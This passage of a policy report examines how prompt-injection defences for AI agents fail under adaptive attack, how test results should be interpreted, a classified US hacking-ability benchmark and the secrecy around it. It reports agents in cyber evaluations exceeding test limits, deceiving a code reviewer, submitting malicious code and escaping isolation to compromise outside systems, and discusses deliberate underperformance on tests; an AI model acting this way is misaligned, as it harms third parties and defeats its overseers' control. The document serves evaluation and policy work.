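Congress could fix this by giving the centre a right of access, but the government could act faster through its own purchasing. Agencies could refuse to buy an agent unless its supplier had submitted it to NIST for a hijacking test and agreed to let NIST publish the result. Private buyers could then see published results for many of the agents on the market, and ask the other suppliers why they had no results to show.

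## Twelve published defences tested again by attackers who adapted

A good result on a published hijacking test often doesn't mean that a product is hard to attack, and in those cases the test doesn't help buyers. Researchers have repeatedly published defences with attack success rates close to zero, and others have then defeated them by changing the attack. A fixed test tries the same attacks on every product, while in an adaptive test the attackers study the particular defence and adjust their attacks until one works or they run out of time.

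### The 2025 retest

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three of the defences (Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO) change the text the model receives, for instance by repeating the user's request after each email it reads. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters meant to recognise malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs an email assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action again, an instruction in the inbox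 probably caused it.

There was no common benchmark, so the team mostly tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. They tested eight defences on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI used in its hijacking tests, and tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attacker had to make the model produce a specified phrase in the StruQ test, and perform a different text-sorting task from the one it was given in the Data Sentinel test.

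Most of the attacks were automated. A program wrote a candidate attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the response and used the score to write a better one. On AgentDojo it could make up to 800 attempts per case. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it would be to break. It checked successful attacks by hand in case they had only fooled the scoring program.

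Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, most rates rose above 90 per cent. MetaSecAlign's rate went from 2 to 96 per cent, RPO's reached 98 per cent, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time. The table shows the seven defences that the team tested on AgentDojo with the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
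|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted best, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even with no defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. A company could have added a filter that did nothing, run the fixed test and reported a perfect score.

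Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ. Making a model print a phrase is a different task from making an agent leak a file, so StruQ's 100 per cent and PIGuard's 71 per cent don't show which defence is weaker.

The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

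The contest results also depend heavily on what the tester counts. When PromptGuard protected one version of GPT-5 Mini, 1.3 per cent of submissions succeeded, but contestants still beat that challenge and all the others. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1.3 per cent without mentioning that contestants beat the challenge.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

The same thing had happened earlier with defences for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Attack programs usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error changes as each pixel changes. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to these programs, but the adversarial examples still existed. The paper's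 new methods defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The strongest of the nine defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and that classifier still labelled 47 per cent of images correctly under attack.

By 2020 nearly all designers had learned to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. A standard that only told developers to do "adaptive testing" would probably lead to the same half-hearted tests.

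### How large is the gap?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured the gap between fixed and adaptive tests. They took the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each defence, then averaged each across the defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

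These averages probably exaggerate the difference. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, and He and colleagues chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. PIGuard's results are harder to attribute to the difference in cases. On Qwen, it let through an average of 3.3 per cent of fixed attacks but 33.8 per cent of adaptive ones, slightly more than the 32.1 per cent that succeeded against the undefended model on the same 40 cases. *PIArena* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks succeed much more often against nearly all the defences it covers.

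He and colleagues propose their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check that each action follows from the user's request before taking it. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of attack. Attacks from six adaptive programs succeeded on average 2.9 per cent of the time on Qwen and 3.8 per cent on Llama. On Qwen, the agent completed 60.8 per cent of ordinary tasks with the defence and 61.9 per cent without it.

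That is a good result, but most of the twelve defences also looked good when only their designers had tested them. RETA has been tested on 40 cases per model, with no human attackers. In some of its failures, the model correctly identified an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Some designers assume that malicious instructions will get through, so they restrict what the agent can do after reading one. In CaMeL, a model plans the steps from the user's request alone, before the system opens any outside material. If the user asks the agent to email the meeting notes to Bob, an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan. A conventional program also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block the email if the recipient's address came from an untrusted document. Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may use on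 a task and how it may use them.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their retest because their attacks were bound to fail against it in most of the scenarios they selected. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it and nine other defences in *AutoDojo*. Their automated attacker had six rounds to improve each attack, using only feedback on whether it had worked. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28 per cent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three designs that restrict actions, succeeded no more than 11 per cent of the time on any type of task. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also designed ROPE.

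The protection made the agents less useful. CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70 to 46 per cent, while Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most seven percentage points.

Progent reduced task completion much more on a weaker model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent. Their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. This may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of Progent, because they tried only one design and it did worse than the fixed attack. They also work for a company that builds agent security tools on the same principle.

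Restrictions work best when someone can list the permitted actions in advance. The agent in *INFUSE* (2026) writes free-form commands for a computer, which are much harder to sort into safe and unsafe. In its tests, adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent did not measurably improve security, and the Progent version cut useful work by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. The original systems might do better.

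Restrictions also can't help much when the user tells an agent to do whatever a file says, since a malicious instruction in the file is then part of the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems failed on the same few cases, including one of this kind. Outside those cases, the trade-off between security and usefulness may be easing, because RANDORI, a newer design, achieved near-perfect security without becoming less useful.

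Simple measures can be enough for a narrow aim. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

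Suppose a hospital will buy an email assistant only if fewer than 1 per cent of attacks on it succeed. As with the hiring tool, about 300 independent attempts without a success would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate at that confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

However, the 1 per cent applies to each attempt, so someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is no more than 5 per cent, testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

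A developer can also repeat the test until the product passes. If attacks on a product succeed 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 5 per cent chance of withstanding all 300 attempts in a test. A developer who reruns the test with fresh attacks and reports only the best result has about an even chance of getting at least one clean score in 14 runs.

Even a correctly calculated upper bound on the attack success rate fails when the attacker chooses new attacks, because the formula is valid only if future attacks resemble those in the test. PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked every fixed attack, but an adaptive attacker beat it in 71 per cent of cases. If testers had made 300 fixed attempts and PIGuard had blocked them all, they would have calculated an upper bound of 1 per cent.

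The attempts may not be independent either. Many successful attacks may be one attack repeated (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*). Likewise, 300 rewordings of one failed idea reveal little more than a single attempt.

The result also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, which would put the upper limit on the success rate there at about 1.5 per cent. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

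Sometimes no attack succeeds because the attack program isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports that an automated attacker made no progress in most configurations. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

Counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. If 20 independent teams with the same time and information all fail, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that another team like them has less than a 14 per cent chance of succeeding. Getting that figure below 5 per cent would take 59 teams, all failing. No hospital will pay for that, so a test by two or three good teams is closer to an expert opinion than to a statistical guarantee. It is still much better evidence than a clean score on a public list of attacks.

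### What a standard should require

Mathematical proofs of robustness don't extend to language models, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 appears to let each provider set its own acceptance criteria. A standard could still make the tests more credible.

A standard should require tests to state the attacker's budget and level of knowledge. UL rates some safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools, and an AI test could set the working hours, the number of attempts and the information the testers receive. All of these affect the result. On one model, attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 per cent when the attacker knew its design. On GPT-5 Mini with MELON, half of the successful searches needed at least 110 attempts, so a test that stopped at 50 would have missed most of them.

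Attack success also depends on the task. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 17 per cent of cases when the user specified what to do, but in 54 per cent when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as an online to-do list. Tests should therefore include the vague requests that people make.

Testers must be free to change their attacks, and at least some testers should be independent of the developer. A fixed list of attacks is useful for a quick first check, but passing it shouldn't count as compliance.

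Test results should expire, because attacks keep improving. Ma and colleagues compared automated attacks on one filter, DataFilter. With the same number of attempts, the best older method they tried succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, and their new one succeeded 33.4 per cent of the time. A year therefore seems too long for a certificate to stay valid.

A product should be tested again when it changes, including when there are changes to what it connects to. CaMeL treats a database entry as untrusted when one agent reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how the same entry can reach a second agent inside a message from the first, and the second agent then follows it as an instruction. A company that links a tested agent to another therefore can't rely on the old result.

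Finally, the supplier should disclose every run, including the failures. The hospital might then read that three outside teams, each with the design documents and 80 hours, tried to make version 4.2 forward patient records. One team succeeded after 60 hours. The supplier fixed the fault, and the same team then tried for another 80 hours without success. This result is less impressive than "0 per cent", but the hospital can use it to judge whether anyone is likely to spend 60 hours on its records.

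### Cost, repeatability and publication

Adaptive testing is expensive. He and colleagues used 40 cases because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reported a $300,000 prize fund for attacks on leading companies' models. A start-up couldn't pay that, and a standard requiring such spending would raise the barriers that the 2019 order was meant to reduce.

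Automation can make testing cheaper. Ma and colleagues exposed several weak filters with only six rounds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. OpenAI built it partly because human red-teaming doesn't scale and its latest models were already scoring near the maximum on the usual tests. But automated attackers still miss things, as the 69 per cent result in the 2025 contest showed. A standard could accept automated tests for an assistant that only drafts replies, and require human testers for one that can send patient records or money. Suppliers would then have a financial reason to give their agents fewer powers.

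Another objection is that skilled attackers don't produce repeatable results. Ma and colleagues criticise the 2025 retest on these grounds, because people helped to generate many of the attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning by hand and cannot be automated. A certifier doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because any laboratory can replay an attack that works, several times if the model's answers vary. Only a failure to find an attack depends on the laboratory's skill, which an accreditation body could measure by giving laboratories products with known flaws and counting how many they find.

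Publishing successful attacks may help criminals. Nasr and colleagues weighed this risk but decided that keeping quiet would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private but publishes the results for each model. A standard could combine these approaches. The success rate, the attackers' budget and the type of harm would be made public immediately, while the supplier would get the attack itself and a deadline to fix the fault before anyone else sees it.

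## The secret United States tests of frontier models' hacking ability

The United States government's newest AI test is classified. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set it up to measure how well AI models can break into computers. The government publishes neither the details of the attacks nor how often they work, though a supplier can publish success rates while keeping the details private. Officials use the results to decide which models they want to see before release, and a high score brings the developer extra scrutiny rather than a certificate. The test does not measure how well models resist attacks.

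### What the order says

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anyone with such a model can repair the flaws it finds or exploit them. The order aims to give those repairing the flaws a head start.

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to produce a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework. The process measures AI models' cyber capabilities and has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three agencies lead the work: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. NIST has only a consultative role.

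The framework lets a developer take three steps:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

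A water company, for example, could use the model to look for flaws in the software that runs its pumps, and repair them before criminals got the same model. The 30 days end when the partners get access, and the order does not limit how long the public must wait after that, so the total delay could be longer than a month. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days.

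The NSA director's role is less clear than most accounts suggest. The order requires the agencies to "determine the threshold" for a covered model, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Taken literally, this wording means that the director sets the threshold. Most commentators assume the director also decides whether a particular model has crossed it. They are probably right, since the order gives that task to nobody else.

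Developers may not learn much about their own results. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". The order itself says only that agencies will share assessments "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to reply to a developer, and that a developer can do little to challenge a designation based on classified records.

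### How voluntary the arrangement is

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. Developers can therefore ignore the framework without breaking any rule.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all", because developers can choose only whether to hand over access. That is true of models the NSA can already use, such as those on public sale, but the agency needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

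The government has other ways to obtain cooperation. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later. Anthropic has since begun selling a newer Fable model to the public.

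OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request delayed a launch. The evidence is weaker for the Center's further claim that the export controls served as a threat to other companies. The Center infers this mainly from the timing and concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its market will find a request hard to refuse, whatever the government intended.

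### The August framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

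Outsiders know what the framework contains only from people who attended the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, a model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They asked companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because an early version may lack abilities the finished one has.

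The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This protects a part of the industry where small companies and universities do much of their work, but it also limits what the reviews can achieve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Defenders who get early access to a closed model therefore have perhaps half a year before criminals can download something similar and remove its safeguards. The day after the briefings, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

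In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has seen it. There was no sign of publication by early December.

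The secrecy may extend to other tests. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, to stop publishing assessments until the order took effect. The report is second-hand, and any such instruction had exceptions, because CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model in July.

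### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to hide the test questions. If they were public, a model could memorise the answers, as with any public benchmark. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and published solutions would make cheating easier. The test may also use unrepaired flaws in real software, which publishing the questions could reveal.

This hacking test also gives companies an unusual incentive to score low, because a high score can mean a month's delay. A company selling a secure email assistant, by contrast, wants a high score on a security test. A company that knew the hacking tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping the same skills elsewhere. Hiding the tasks makes this much harder.

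None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Examination boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Tech Policy Press suggests an unclassified statement of which kinds of capability lead to designation, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA director decides. The administration's defenders reply that the document will keep changing as the technology does, but it could be published in numbered editions, as NIST has done with its public guidance for years.

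Some of the harm from the secrecy falls on companies that weren't briefed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft, but a start-up whose next model might cross the threshold can't tell investors whether to expect a delay. Less advanced companies will probably escape the reviews altogether, so the disadvantage mainly affects those about to catch up with the leaders.

Choosing trusted partners raises a similar problem. A security firm that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors can win customers with it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to its own party's national committee before an election and denying it to the opposition. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without published criteria for choosing partners, it would be hard to detect.

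Two cryptography standards show how unexplained choices by the NSA can raise suspicions that outsiders can't resolve. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that relied on two constants of unexplained origin. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the constants could hold a secret key for predicting the generator's output, and so could read messages it was supposed to protect. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately inserted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. The NSA had also supplied unexplained "seeds", the starting numbers for elliptic curves in a federal standard of 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor there too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its model had traced the seeds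 to an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. The first suspicion was almost certainly right and the second probably wrong, but for years neither could be settled from the public record. A secret threshold for AI models likewise leaves outsiders unable to settle suspicions about how it was chosen.

### One body that sets the standard and applies it

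The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If a faulty task made a dangerous model look harmless, correcting the error would fall to the official who had approved the task.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's function.

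The research centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, since the Defense Department pays for much of their work. Their findings would also stay classified, so the public would still have to trust them. But a second team could catch technical errors, and the Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable. Publishing the criteria for partners would be even easier. Disclosing that water utilities above a certain size qualify, for example, would reveal nothing about the test.

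### A public alternative: the Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and CAISI showed in July 2026 that governments can publish useful results about hacking ability. They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST published the results online on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to make it available for download.

One of the assessment's two main parts was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached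 that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other part simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models succeeded six and seven times.

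One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. NIST also warns that the simulated network had no one defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. The result indicates that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it a way in, but provides little evidence about whether it could attack a well-run bank.

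The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The publicly available versions of the American models have safeguards, so a customer can't conclude from the scores alone that they are more dangerous products than Kimi K3.

Because the benchmark is public and the model is downloadable, outsiders can repeat the ExploitBench half of the assessment and look for errors. But a model's training data may include descriptions of the security flaws used in the benchmark. The government could use a secret test to designate models and publish results on older tasks so that outsiders can judge whether the designations make sense. Publishing scores would give attackers little help, since they can already try the model and would still have to find a target.

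### When the test itself attacks someone

Tests of hacking ability can harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026, five days after publishing the Kimi results, AISI discovered that agents in a routine evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

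The agents had not escaped, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It did this, and turned off the developers' filters, because real attackers have internet access and a test without it could underestimate a model. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to monitor the test live.

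OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber evaluations. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* notes that Anthropic had also disclosed agents breaking out of test environments and acting maliciously online.

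These events were few and happened in unusual conditions, and AISI cannot say how far the agents in its test understood that their targets were real. But better models won't necessarily solve the problem. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

No technical standard appears to govern how testers should contain a model. The August framework reportedly requires secure storage and access logs, which protect the model from thieves and careless insiders, but it is not known whether it also limits what the model can reach. AISI has its own sandboxing guidelines, but they bind nobody else. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs follow published biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for government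 agencies to publish a similar scale for AI within six months, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, with safeguards set for each level.

A containment standard could start from the changes AISI is making. Testers would have to justify any internet access, monitor each run live and decide in advance what an agent can reach if it ignores its instructions. They would also check that the task has a solution, because some of AISI's agents were misled into believing they could succeed only by going outside the exercise. These precautions require far fewer resources than adaptive security testing, and they would protect people who never agreed to take part.

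The standard should also require testers to report incidents. AISI informed the affected parties, published its findings and is arranging an outside review. If the same thing happened during a classified test, Executive Order 14409 would not require the NSA to tell anyone outside the government.

### Mandatory testing and OpenAI's yardstick

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside testing should be mandatory for frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would also require risk assessments, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

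David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of competitors. The suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for rules, because it can afford compliance more easily than a newcomer. But these rules would apply to Anthropic and a handful of companies of similar strength. The charge fits the August framework at least as well, because three leading developers commented on a draft that their smaller competitors have never seen, whereas a law would have to be public.

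OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such limits require a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

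To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one word at a time and records the probability the model gave each word before seeing it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), and a lower value means the model predicted the text better. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

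The measure is cheap to run and doesn't require anyone to release an agent onto a network. However, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

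The objection about gaming is strong because a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse, as with the hacking test. It could adjust a finished model to predict ordinary text badly while keeping its skill at programming. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a working program, could have a similar effect even if the developer didn't intend to deceive. It can make a model far better at hacking with little or no improvement in its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore let through the kind of model that Executive Order 14409 was meant to catch. Regulators would also need to test dangerous abilities directly, using tasks the developer has not seen.
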